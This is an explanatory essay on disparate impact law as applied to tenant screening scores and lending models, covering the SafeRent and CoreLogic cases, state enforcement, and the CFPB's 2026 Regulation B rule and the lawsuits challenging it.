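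Secrecy is another reason to look at outcomes. Vendors treat their formulas as trade secrets, so a rejected applicant rarely learns what counted against them, and the landlord may not know either. An outsider who can't inspect the formula may still be able to find out who gets approved.

The data also carry the effects of earlier exclusion. *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), a comment letter to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) from lawyers for low-income consumers at the National Consumer Law Center, reviews the usual ingredients of a tenant score. Fewer than one in five renters are Black, but landlords file more than half of all eviction cases against Black renters, a filing rate more than four times that for other renters. In one large study, 22 percent of eviction records were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented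 the tenant's history. Screening companies also more often attach the wrong person's criminal record to Latino, Asian and Black renters, because these groups have fewer unique surnames.

The center argues that no definitive public evidence shows that credit history predicts whether people pay rent. Credit scores predict late payment on loans, but many households in financial trouble pay the rent first. The lack of public evidence does not show that credit history fails to predict rent payment. Landlords and vendors hold most of the records that could settle the question, and they have little reason to publish them.

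Someone who wants to exclude a group can also use a neutral rule to hide that intent. The center cites a California lawyer for landlords who said in a 2024 broadcast that he had long advised clients to use credit checks to screen out tenants with housing vouchers. A housing voucher is a public subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord, and California forbids landlords to refuse people for having one. Few landlords state their motives so openly, so a tenant who has to prove intent will usually fail.

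The center lists dozens of lending cases to show what disparate impact theory has achieved. In one, the Justice Department alleged that Luther Burbank Savings would not make certain home loans in California for less than $400,000, and that very few of its borrowers were Black or Hispanic as a result. In 2012 the bank agreed to pay $2 million and drop the minimum. Such a case is hard to bring without disparate impact, since a minimum loan size applies to borrowers of every race. But the government might have won some of the other cases by proving intent. Many of those banks had put nearly all their branches and advertising in white areas, and federal regulators described one lender's conduct as "deliberate discrimination".

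### The three-step test

HUD, which enforces the Fair Housing Act, wrote a test for disparate impact into its regulations in 2013. Federal courts had already used similar tests for decades. The burden of proof changes hands at each step:

1. The person challenging a policy must show that it caused a discriminatory effect, or predictably will.
2. The company must then show that the policy is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
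3. If the company succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Suppose 200 people from each of two groups apply to the landlord with the cut-off of 600. The landlord approves 160 people from group A (80 percent) and 100 from group B (50 percent), an adverse impact ratio of 0.63. At step one, a rejected applicant has to show that the cut-off caused this gap, rather than something else, such as incomplete applications.

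At step two, the landlord presents its rent records. Of the tenants who scored at least 600, 6 percent fell two months behind, compared with 15 percent of those who scored less. That difference is a good reason to screen applicants in some way. At step three, the applicant shows that a rule based on past rent payments would also have kept the share of tenants falling behind at 6 percent, while approving 155 people from group A and 124 from group B. The ratio would rise to 0.80. The landlord loses because it could have met the same need with a smaller gap, even though some gap would remain.

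Both sides would struggle to get this evidence. A landlord that has always refused people with scores below 600 has no such tenants in its records, so it would have to use the vendor's figures. The applicant would have even less evidence. The National Consumer Law Center calls the first step "a formidable challenge" for consumers, who usually can't see a company's policies or compare their treatment with other people's until a court orders the company to hand over documents. This secrecy is one of the main obstacles to judging scores by their effects, although it is also one of the best arguments for doing so.

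The test is more forgiving than its critics sometimes suggest, because a gap only starts the inquiry. The lender in the previous section would have a strong case at step two, because the applicants it rated high-risk were in fact more likely to default. The reliable borrowers it refused in group B would then need to find a model that served the lender equally well and excluded fewer of them.

HUD rewrote the test in 2020, during the first Trump administration. Plaintiffs now had to allege that a policy was "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary" before seeing any of the company's documents. HUD also created a defense for policies that predict an outcome. A lender could show that the borrowers it had approved from a protected group defaulted at least as often as comparable borrowers outside it. The reasoning was that an unfairly strict model would have approved only the group's safest members,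 who would default less often.

The lender in the previous section could have used this defense, because in both groups 10 percent of the people it approved defaulted. HUD had in effect chosen calibration over equal error rates as the measure of a fair score, although plaintiffs could still propose a less discriminatory policy.

The 2020 rule never took effect because a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it, warning that such changes risked "effectively neutering" disparate impact liability. HUD formally restored the 2013 test in 2023. In January 2026, it proposed removing the test from its regulations as part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact.

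### The limits set by the Supreme Court

HUD can change its own regulations, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act itself covers disparate impact. The case concerned a Texas agency that awarded federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A Dallas nonprofit complained that the agency kept the city segregated by approving too many projects in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs.

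The justices held, five to four, that the nonprofit could bring such a claim. The act makes it illegal to refuse to rent or sell a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race, and the majority read the quoted phrase as referring to the results of an action. They also pointed to a 1988 amendment that allows landlords to turn away people convicted of making or dealing drugs, which Congress would hardly have needed if only intentional discrimination were illegal.

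The same ruling set limits. A plaintiff must identify a policy that caused the statistical gap, a requirement the majority called "robust causality". Companies and agencies must be allowed to explain the valid interests their policies serve. The law should remove only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", and courts should prefer race-neutral remedies. The majority feared that without such limits, defendants would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. When the Dallas nonprofit's case returned to the trial court, the judge dismissed it in 2016 because the group had not shown that a specific policy caused the gap.

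Federal appeals courts disagree about how much "robust causality" added. A footnote in the Second Circuit's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026) describes the different readings. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, thinks the Supreme Court announced a "more demanding test" than HUD's. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, does not think juries must hear the phrase "robust causality", but it agrees that defendants are not liable for disparities they did not cause.

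This disagreement matters for scores because a landlord who refuses people with low credit scores can say they did not create the racial difference in those scores. A rejected applicant can reply that the difference kept nobody out of an apartment until the landlord adopted a cut-off. In 2019, the Fifth Circuit took a position close to the landlord's in a case about Dallas landlords who refused all housing vouchers. It upheld the dismissal of the case partly because the landlords' policy had not caused Black families to make up most of the area's voucher holders.

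If every court reasoned that way, very few challenges to scores would reach the second step, since most of the gaps that scores produce begin outside the company that uses them. The applicant's reading seems closer to HUD's 2013 wording, which requires the plaintiff to show that the challenged practice caused a discriminatory effect, but not that it caused the underlying inequality.

### Louis v. SafeRent

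The best-known challenge to a tenant score began in Massachusetts in 2021, when Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment managed by Metropolitan Management Group. The company turned her down because of her SafeRent Score. She offered references from two landlords showing she had paid rent early or on time for 16 years. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She eventually rented a place that cost $200 more, in a less desirable area.

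Louis sued in 2022 with Monica Douglas, another Black voucher holder, and a local community agency. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Kelley (2023) set out how they said the score worked. SafeRent combined credit history, bankruptcies, past-due accounts, evictions and other records into a number from 200 to 800. Each landlord chose a minimum, and SafeRent returned a decision to accept, decline or accept with conditions. Landlords could not change the formula, and SafeRent did not tell them how it weighted each item.

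The plaintiffs complained of two choices in the formula. The first was its heavy use of credit history, including debts that had nothing to do with renting. They cited these figures for American consumers in October 2021:

| | Median credit score | Share with subprime scores |
|---|---|---|
| White | 725 | 18.3% |
| Hispanic | 661 | 31.5% |
| Black | 612 | 45.1% |

A landlord who refused everyone with a subprime score would accept 81.7 percent of these white consumers, 68.5 percent of the Hispanic consumers and 54.9 percent of the Black consumers. The adverse impact ratios would be 0.84 for Hispanic consumers and 0.67 for Black consumers. But a SafeRent Score is not a credit score, and people who apply for apartments with vouchers are not typical consumers, so the plaintiffs would have needed figures for the SafeRent Score itself at trial.

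Their second objection was that the score ignored vouchers. Louis's voucher paid about 69 percent of her rent. For a $1,600 apartment, the housing authority would pay $1,104 a month and the tenant $496, and the tenant could ask for relief after losing a job. According to the complaint, a score that leaves this out will overstate the risk of renting to voucher holders. This was probably the stronger of the two objections, because it suggested a possible alternative for step three. According to Kelley's summary of the complaint, applicants with higher SafeRent Scores generally outperform those with lower ones, so the score may well have had some predictive value for renters in general. It was less clear whether it worked for people whose rent came mostly from the government.

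SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords made the final decisions. The Justice Department and HUD filed a statement opposing that argument. In the Justice Department's announcement of the filing, HUD's general counsel said that screening policies are not exempt from the act "just because decisions are made by algorithm".

In July 2023, Kelley allowed the Fair Housing Act claims against both SafeRent and Metropolitan to go ahead. According to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a case summary by the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, she found it sufficient that the plaintiffs alleged that landlords relied solely on the score and that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters. She dismissed the claims under a state consumer protection law. A judge has to treat the factual allegations as true at this stage, so Kelley decided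 only that the plaintiffs would have a case if they could prove them.

They never had to, because SafeRent agreed to settle for $2.275 million. Kelley approved the settlement in November 2024. It bars SafeRent from putting a score on its reports in certain cases, including when the applicant uses a voucher. If SafeRent develops a new score, an outside organization acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it first. Kelley kept the power to enforce the agreement for five years after SafeRent confirmed that it had changed its practices (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Final Approval Order*, 2024).

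SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that its scores were legal. Nobody established in court how large the gap was, whether the score predicted missed rent, or whether a better formula existed. The case still shows that the threat of a disparate impact trial can lead a vendor to change its product, even when the plaintiffs haven't seen the formula.

### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

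The second case involved the same company, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, and a different product, CrimSAFE, which searches criminal records for landlords. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in an accident, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran his name through CrimSAFE. The result was "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential refused him.

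Arroyo did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. A court official told her the following April that the charge had been withdrawn, and WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, 14 months after the refusal. Arroyo sued CoreLogic, arguing that screening people by criminal record had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit that had helped her, made the same claim on behalf of Black applicants.

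After a ten-day trial, the district court decided that the Fair Housing Act did not cover CoreLogic. The Second Circuit disagreed in February 2026. The judges wrote that the act does not exempt any type of defendant and that a company can break it without being a landlord. But they ruled for CoreLogic because Arroyo had not shown at step one that the company caused the refusal.

The Second Circuit judges relied on a 2017 Supreme Court decision that requires a "direct relation" between a defendant's conduct and the harm under the Fair Housing Act. Foreseeable harm isn't enough. In the judges' view, decisions by the landlord, WinnResidential, came between the CrimSAFE software and the refusal. WinnResidential chose which types of offenses counted, how serious they had to be and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. It also chose who could see the details,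 what message came with the report, and whether to refuse the applicant. The default message told the landlord to check that the records applied to the applicant and then follow its own policies.

Arroyo's lawyers had also tried an argument from employment law. A company can be liable if a biased supervisor gets someone fired by feeding false complaints to an unbiased manager who doesn't look into them. The judges replied that this argument works only when the decision-maker is a "mere conduit" for someone else, whereas WinnResidential had applied its own criteria to accurate records.

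CoreLogic gave landlords the full criminal record by default, but WinnResidential had hidden the details from its on-site staff because it worried that they would approve people to earn commissions. The leasing agent therefore saw only that a record existed, did not check it, and told Arroyo that her son had been refused. When a state agency asked for an explanation, WinnResidential said it did not know the facts behind such findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. Each company could blame the other, and for more than a year nobody with authority seems to have considered whether an old shoplifting charge was a reason to keep a disabled man from living with his mother.

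The judges dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim without considering its merits. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, an organization can't sue merely because it spent money opposing what a company does. This limit could matter as much as the ruling on causation, because individual tenants seldom know about any application but their own, and the groups best placed to collect evidence of a pattern will now find it harder to bring their own cases.

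### Vendors whose own formula decides

The CoreLogic ruling protects a vendor that lets the landlord set the criteria. It does not settle whether a vendor is also protected when its own formula produces the recommendation, as the plaintiffs said happened in the SafeRent case.

| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| What the landlord receives | Records that match its settings | A score and a recommendation |
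| Who decides what counts against an applicant | Landlord | Vendor |
| Can the landlord see the reason? | Yes, by default | Not the weights |
| Who sets the threshold | Landlord | Landlord |
| Who makes the final decision | Landlord | Landlord |
| Result in court | No liability, after a trial | Claim allowed to proceed, then a settlement |

A future plaintiff could argue that a landlord that buys a secret formula and follows it without exception is a mere conduit. Metropolitan's letter to Louis would be good evidence, since the company told her it could not override the result. A landlord that doesn't know how the score works can hardly claim to have judged for itself what should go into it.

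The vendor would answer that the landlord still chose to buy the score, set the minimum and sent the refusal. The Second Circuit judges wrote that liability extends only to harm at "the first step" after the defendant's conduct, and a landlord's choice of minimum might count as an intervening step. That choice can decide the outcome, as the rent did in the earlier income example. The conduit argument also comes from cases about passing on someone's discriminatory intent, and judges may hesitate to apply it to a formula that has no intent.

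The plaintiff probably has the better argument where the landlord follows the recommendation automatically, because the landlord then chooses only a number on a scale it doesn't understand. But no appeals court has decided the point, and it may depend on fairly small details of the software. The Second Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in Massachusetts, which is in the First Circuit.

Vendors can improve their legal position by offering more settings and firmer disclaimers. TransUnion already tells landlords not to decline anyone because of its income estimate, and a similar instruction helped CoreLogic. Such changes would be useful if they made landlords look more closely at each applicant, but there is reason to doubt that they would, because WinnResidential's leasing agent ignored a similar message.

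A tenant can sue the landlord instead. The Second Circuit left open whether WinnResidential's own policies broke the law, and Kelley let the claims against Metropolitan continue. At step two, a landlord would have to defend a formula it has never seen, which would give it a strong reason to demand evidence from the vendor before buying. But a single formula can affect applicants in thousands of buildings, and a judgment against one landlord leaves it in use at the rest.

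### What the states have done

A change in federal policy does not repeal state discrimination and consumer protection laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts used its consumer protection law against Earnest, a student loan company that approved and priced loans partly with automated models. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) outlines the case, and the settlement agreement gives the details.

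Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Like the neighborhood mean in the income example, this variable made an applicant's score depend partly on other people, in this case on their defaults. The attorney general alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points because of it, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

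The other allegations concerned people and simple rules as much as models. Until 2018, underwriters could overrule the model without a written policy on when to do so, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Earnest then designed another model partly to reproduce decisions from that period. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card. It also gave some applicants the wrong reason for their rejection, because employees had to choose from a menu that didn't always list the real one.

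Earnest denied all of this but agreed to pay $2.5 million. It must stop using the default rate and the college's rank, test its models every year, and use models whose decisions it can explain. It must also keep each applicant's data, the model's prediction, the decision and, for loans it made, the repayment history. Both sides need these records for the three-step test but usually lack them. As in the SafeRent case, no court ruled on the allegations, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office did not state in the agreement how large the racial gap was.

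New Jersey wrote the test into state regulations. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on December 15, 2025, and cover housing, lending, employment and other fields. The rules mostly resemble federal law, but they change the third step for housing and housing finance. A landlord or mortgage lender must show that no less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas in employment cases the person complaining must show that one does.

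Placing this burden on the company could make a large difference when the policy is a secret formula. A rejected tenant has no way to build a better model than the vendor's, but the landlord or lender can at least ask the vendor what else it tried. The state does not expect companies to rule out every conceivable alternative. A company can meet the burden by explaining which options it considered and why it chose the one it did, but it would struggle to do so if it had never considered any.

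Both sides need empirical evidence, such as approval rates by group. Anecdotes or speculation alone are not enough. People can challenge a policy once the company has approved or announced it, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. A company must tie its policy to a "substantial" interest, which the rules define as a core interest directly related to what the company does.

New Jersey officials present the state's disparate-impact rules as a clarification. Their press release, reproduced in Insider NJ's *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* (2025), says the rules create no additional liability. The law firm Morgan Lewis largely agrees in *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025), but reads the rules as a sign of where the state may focus its enforcement, including on credit checks, criminal records and automated screening.

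In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states published the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The states were California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. The attorneys general argue that disparate impact is a long-established and constitutional part of civil rights law, and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute passed by Congress. They also defend disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" well-disguised intentional discrimination. They add that companies are responsible for checking that their policies are fair, and that collecting data can help.

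According to a footnote, the guidance creates no new rights or duties, so its effect will depend on how many cases like Earnest's the states bring. California's legislature has passed a bill that would let the state do more of this work in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). In states with no such plans, a rejected applicant can still use the Fair Housing Act and the 2015 ruling, but will more often have to find a lawyer and collect evidence without a public agency's help.

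## The case for outlawing only intentional discrimination

The Trump administration, the Mortgage Bankers Association and the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, want discrimination law to cover only disparate treatment. On this view, a lender breaks the law by treating someone worse because of race, but not merely by having a racial gap in its approval rates. A score that ignores race and applies one threshold to everyone is then roughly what the civil rights laws required. The standard is also easier to follow, because a lender knows whether it meant to exclude anyone but can't know whether a judge will decide years later that another formula would have worked as well with a smaller gap.

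President Trump made this federal policy in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, which commits the government to eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the order told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include such liability. An executive order can't amend a statute, so the agencies turned to their own regulations. In April 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rules on credit discrimination. It explained its reasons and described the objections it had received in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

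### What the credit statute's words cover

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act says a lender may not "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other listed characteristics. The CFPB argues that these words concern a lender's reasons, and that Congress used different words when it meant to cover results. One example is the Fair Housing Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which the Supreme Court relied on in 2015.

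One clause of the federal law on age discrimination at work forbids employers to discriminate against a worker because of age, and a neighboring clause forbids certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a plurality of the Supreme Court read only the second clause as covering disparate impact. The credit statute has a clause similar to the first but lacks the "otherwise adversely affect" wording.

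Consumer advocates can reply by citing another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. It forbids lenders "to discriminate against any person" in making a loan available because of race, and doesn't mention results either. Yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this section covers disparate impact too. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained why, and that the same section lets appraisers consider factors other than race, an exemption nobody would need if only intentional discrimination were illegal. The credit statute's exemptions, by contrast, allow lenders to do things that would otherwise count as disparate treatment, such as using age in a scoring system. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it wrote the rest of the section.

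The legislative history supports the advocates of disparate impact. When Congress added race to the statute in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case in which the Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the credit rules, relied on such reports when it added an "effects test" to Regulation B in 1977.

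The CFPB replies that committee reports are not law. Some supporters of its rule add that Congress chose the key words in 1974, two years before the reports. That argument is weaker, because Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976.

The two sides also disagree about a punitive damages clause that requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. Advocates take this to mean that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB says the clause may only distinguish degrees of intent, down to reckless disregard for the law, which the agency calls "a form of intentional behavior".

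The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact under the statute and two have assumed it without deciding, but none analyzed the wording closely. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, think it unclear whether courts will side with the agency. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so neither the 1977 reading nor the 2026 one binds them. The textual argument is serious, but the Court's treatment of home loans makes the question closer than the CFPB suggests.

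### Whether liability for gaps leads to racial balancing

The landlord with the cut-off of 600 approved 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B. If it feared a lawsuit and wanted an adverse impact ratio of 0.8, it would have to approve 64 percent of group B, or 28 more of that group's 200 applicants. The quickest way is to lower the cut-off for group B alone, which is disparate treatment. The administration worries that companies do much the same less openly, by adjusting a formula until the results by race look legally safe.

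Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales". The CFPB likewise argues that the law pushes lenders to study their results by race and then change policies because of what they find. It cites the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. The agency doesn't call disparate impact unconstitutional, but argues that its reading of the statute avoids the constitutional question.

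Opponents of the rule complained that the CFPB gave no example of a lender balancing its approvals by race. The three-step test sets no target ratio, and the Supreme Court imposed limits in 2015 to prevent quotas. Opponents also argued that credit differs from college admissions because a bank can approve one borrower without refusing another. This argument is stronger for loans than for apartments, since only one household can rent a given apartment.

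Disagreement remains even if nobody uses quotas. In the earlier example, the rule based on past rent payments approved 24 more people in group B and five fewer in group A, with no increase in missed rent. The new rule is the same for everyone, but if the landlord adopts it to narrow the gap between the groups, at least five people in group A lose an apartment because of a choice made partly for its racial effect. Critics of disparate impact consider that a racial motive. Its defenders reply that those applicants had no special claim to the old cut-off, which excluded more people in group B than the landlord's business required.

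The defenders have the better argument when the two rules predict equally well, because the landlord has no business reason to insist on the one with the larger racial gap. The critics' argument gets stronger as the new rule becomes less accurate, because the landlord is then giving up accuracy to change the racial totals.

### Gaps that lenders did not create

In the earlier lending example, 16 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B would default. If the difference comes from lower family savings or less secure jobs, the lender didn't cause it, and a score that didn't reflect it would lead to more bad loans. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in 2015, objected to presuming that an institution with a neutral policy is "guilty of discrimination until proved innocent". The executive order describes disparate impact as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination whenever outcomes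 differ.

The Texas housing agency and CoreLogic both defeated disparate impact claims, so that description doesn't fit the cases. A fairer complaint is that defending even a sound score takes years and a lot of money, so a company may settle a case it would have won, as SafeRent perhaps did.

One industry group told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to lend to people who will repay and to drop policies that get in the way. This is true to the extent that lenders can tell when they are losing good borrowers, but refused applicants leave no repayment record, so a needless barrier can cost a lender money for years without anyone noticing. The incentive is also weak for a landlord with ten good applicants for one apartment, who loses almost nothing if a needless barrier excludes some of them.

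Differences in risk may not explain the whole gap either. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a National Consumer Law Center press release, cites a report by New York's attorney general. According to the report, as of 2023 lenders refused mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Such comparisons can miss something the lender saw in the file, but they are evidence against the idea that gaps merely reflect the risks lenders measure.

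### Legal risk and new models

The CFPB expects lenders to save money on testing models for disparate impact, documenting the business reasons for their policies, training staff and defending lawsuits. It also expects them to experiment more with automated underwriting, risk-based pricing and new sources of data. This is plausible, because a lender unsure whether a new model is legal may keep using an old score that can't rate people with little credit history, leaving them without credit.

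The CFPB says it knows of no data that would allow a reliable estimate of how much lenders will save. It uses estimates for other rules to put the one-time cost of adjusting to this one at no more than about $5,600 to $9,600 per company, and expects the actual cost to be lower.

A consumer group pointed out a tension between two of the CFPB's claims. The agency counts the end of disparate impact testing as a benefit to lenders, but it also argues that borrowers will lose little because other laws will keep lenders attentive to disparities. Lenders can save a lot by dropping the tests only if those other laws do little to protect borrowers. The agency responded that lenders may change nothing but would still gain from shorter government examinations. It admits that some people harmed by neutral policies "may be more likely to be denied credit or to pay higher prices".

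### The housing proposal

HUD has withdrawn some of its guidance, and on January 14, 2026 it proposed to delete the three-step test from its regulations. It allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60. HUD does not deny that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, which the Supreme Court has settled. It argues that courts should work out the test themselves, that case law has developed since 2013, and that courts owe the regulation no deference after *Loper Bright*.

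HUD also writes that deleting the regulation would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. This is mostly right for people who can afford to sue, because courts applied similar tests before 2013 and can continue to do so. It is less reassuring for a tenant without a lawyer who would have complained to HUD, because an agency under orders to give disparate impact a low priority is unlikely to investigate a landlord's cut-off, with or without the regulation.

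One industry group that supported the CFPB's rule asked the agency to delete the old sentence on the effects test and leave the question to the courts, much as HUD proposed to do. The CFPB refused and wrote its own answer into Regulation B.

### The three parts of the credit rule

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its November 2025 proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency had never before interpreted the statute to exclude disparate impact.

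The first part replaces the sentence endorsing the effects test with one rejecting it. The CFPB also changed its official commentary on credit scoring, deleting a warning that people could challenge neutral factors in a score because of their effects. The commentary still states that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment".

The second part narrows the ban on discouraging applicants. Since 1975, Regulation B has forbidden lenders to use a protected characteristic as a basis for discouraging people from applying. The commentary extended this to "acts or practices", and federal agencies used it against lenders that kept their branches and advertising out of Black and Hispanic areas. The new version covers only words and images directed at applicants or possible applicants, and only if the lender knows, or has reason to know,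 that they would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic.

Under the new definition of discouragement, a lender still breaks the rule if it tells a retired person not to bother applying, but its decisions about where to open branches or advertise no longer count. An invitation to one group also does not count as discouraging people who were not its "intended recipients". If a bank's income estimates keep most residents of a Black neighborhood off its mailing list, the bank has not discouraged them under this definition.

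The CFPB says redlining remains illegal because lenders still can't refuse people or give them worse terms because of race. It accepts that lenders may leave some groups out of advertising campaigns or close branches that elderly, minority and low-income customers rely on. It also expects lenders to be freer to reach out to neglected groups. One commenter pointed out that people who never apply don't appear as refusals in the mortgage data lenders must report, so a lender that keeps people from applying can look fairer in that data.

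The third part restricts special-purpose credit programs, which reserve credit for people with "special social needs". In 1976, Congress exempted these programs from the ban on discrimination. A bank could, for example, limit a loan program to Black business owners if its usual standards would probably lead it to refuse them or offer them worse terms. For-profit lenders may no longer choose participants by race, color, national origin or sex. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused because of that characteristic.

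This part follows from the same principle as the first, since a program for Black borrowers treats other applicants worse because of their race. The CFPB reasons that lenders can't legally refuse people because of race, so no program is needed to overcome such refusals. Consumer advocates reply that Congress evidently didn't think the ban on racial discrimination in credit would be enough, because it created the exemption in the same law. They also say no lender will collect the new evidence, since it would be a record of the lender's own illegal refusals.

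The statute still contains the exemption, but the National Consumer Law Center concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule "practically eliminates" these programs at for-profit lenders. The CFPB believes few existed. It later withdrew a 2020 advisory on how to set one up, calling it "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. Lenders can still run programs for particular areas or income levels, as long as people of every race can apply and the criteria are not proxies for race.

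### When a model selects the proxy

The new commentary still forbids neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics", but only if someone "designed or applied" them intending to help or harm people because of those characteristics. A bank manager who picks a variable to keep out Black borrowers is clearly breaking the law, but cases in which a model selected the variable are harder to decide.

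The imaginary bank's model used changes of last name and joint accounts to detect divorced customers, so those variables were a proxy for marital status. But the training process had no intentions, and the staff who ran it wanted only accurate forecasts. On the most natural reading of the commentary, the bank has done nothing wrong, even though it would break the law if it asked customers about a divorce and refused them because of it.

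The answer is less certain if the bank later tests the model, learns that the variables are proxies for marital status, and keeps them. A divorced customer could argue that the bank now "applies" them knowingly. The customer could also quote the CFPB's remark, in the dispute over damages, that reckless disregard for the law is a form of intent. The bank would answer that it keeps the variables to predict default, and that knowing about a side effect is different from wanting it. That defense is weak here, because the variables predict default only through marital status. It would be much stronger for a variable like frequent moves, which also predicts default in its own right. Most real proxies are like frequent moves in this respect, so lenders would probably win most of these cases.

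Outlawing only intentional discrimination gives lenders a reason not to test their models, because testing creates evidence against them and a bank that never tests can't know that its model contains a proxy. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The agency declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also left the courts to decide whether statistics alone can support a claim of intentional discrimination.

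A rule that bans only intentional discrimination may be a greater obstacle to lenders who are trying to help. Suppose one bank offers better terms in certain neighborhoods because their residents are mostly Black, while another bank's model gives the same neighborhoods lower scores, though no one planned it. Only the first bank has the forbidden intention. Supporters of the rule would say this is the correct result, since only that bank acted because of race. People who judge a score by who gets loans will think the result is backwards.

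### What a rejected applicant can still claim

Intentional discrimination remains illegal in every kind of credit and housing. Claims based on effects now depend on what the person applied for:

| Application | Federal claim based on effects | State claim based on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment | Yes, in court, under the Fair Housing Act | Where state law allows it |
| Mortgage | Yes, in court, under the Fair Housing Act | Where state law allows it |
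| Credit card, car loan, student loan or business loan | No, on the CFPB's reading of the credit statute | Where state law allows it |

The rule therefore has the least effect on the tenant scores and mortgage models that feature in most arguments about redlining, and the most on credit cards and other loans not secured by a home, where lenders also use predicted income. Someone refused a card in a state without its own disparate impact law would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the statute. Mortgage applicants also lose some protection, because government examiners who apply Regulation B will no longer look for unjustified gaps.

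Banks that operate nationally may not change much, since they still have to comply with the Fair Housing Act and the strictest state laws. One commenter told the CFPB to expect no material change in how banks organize their fair lending work. If that is correct, the rule will do less harm and give lenders less freedom than its opponents and supporters expect.

### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organization, sued the CFPB and its acting director, Russell Vought, over the agency's Regulation B rule in federal court in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. NFHA lists its co-plaintiffs as Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS and SolasAI advise on fair lending, so they have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test their models. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule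 is arbitrary, contradicts the statute and exceeds the CFPB's authority, and that the agency skipped required procedures. They also challenge Vought's appointment as acting director, which they say is enough by itself to invalidate the rule.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit against the CFPB on October 29, in federal court in Massachusetts. Lawyers from the Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center represent them. Rouzer describes the suit as challenging all three parts of the rule.

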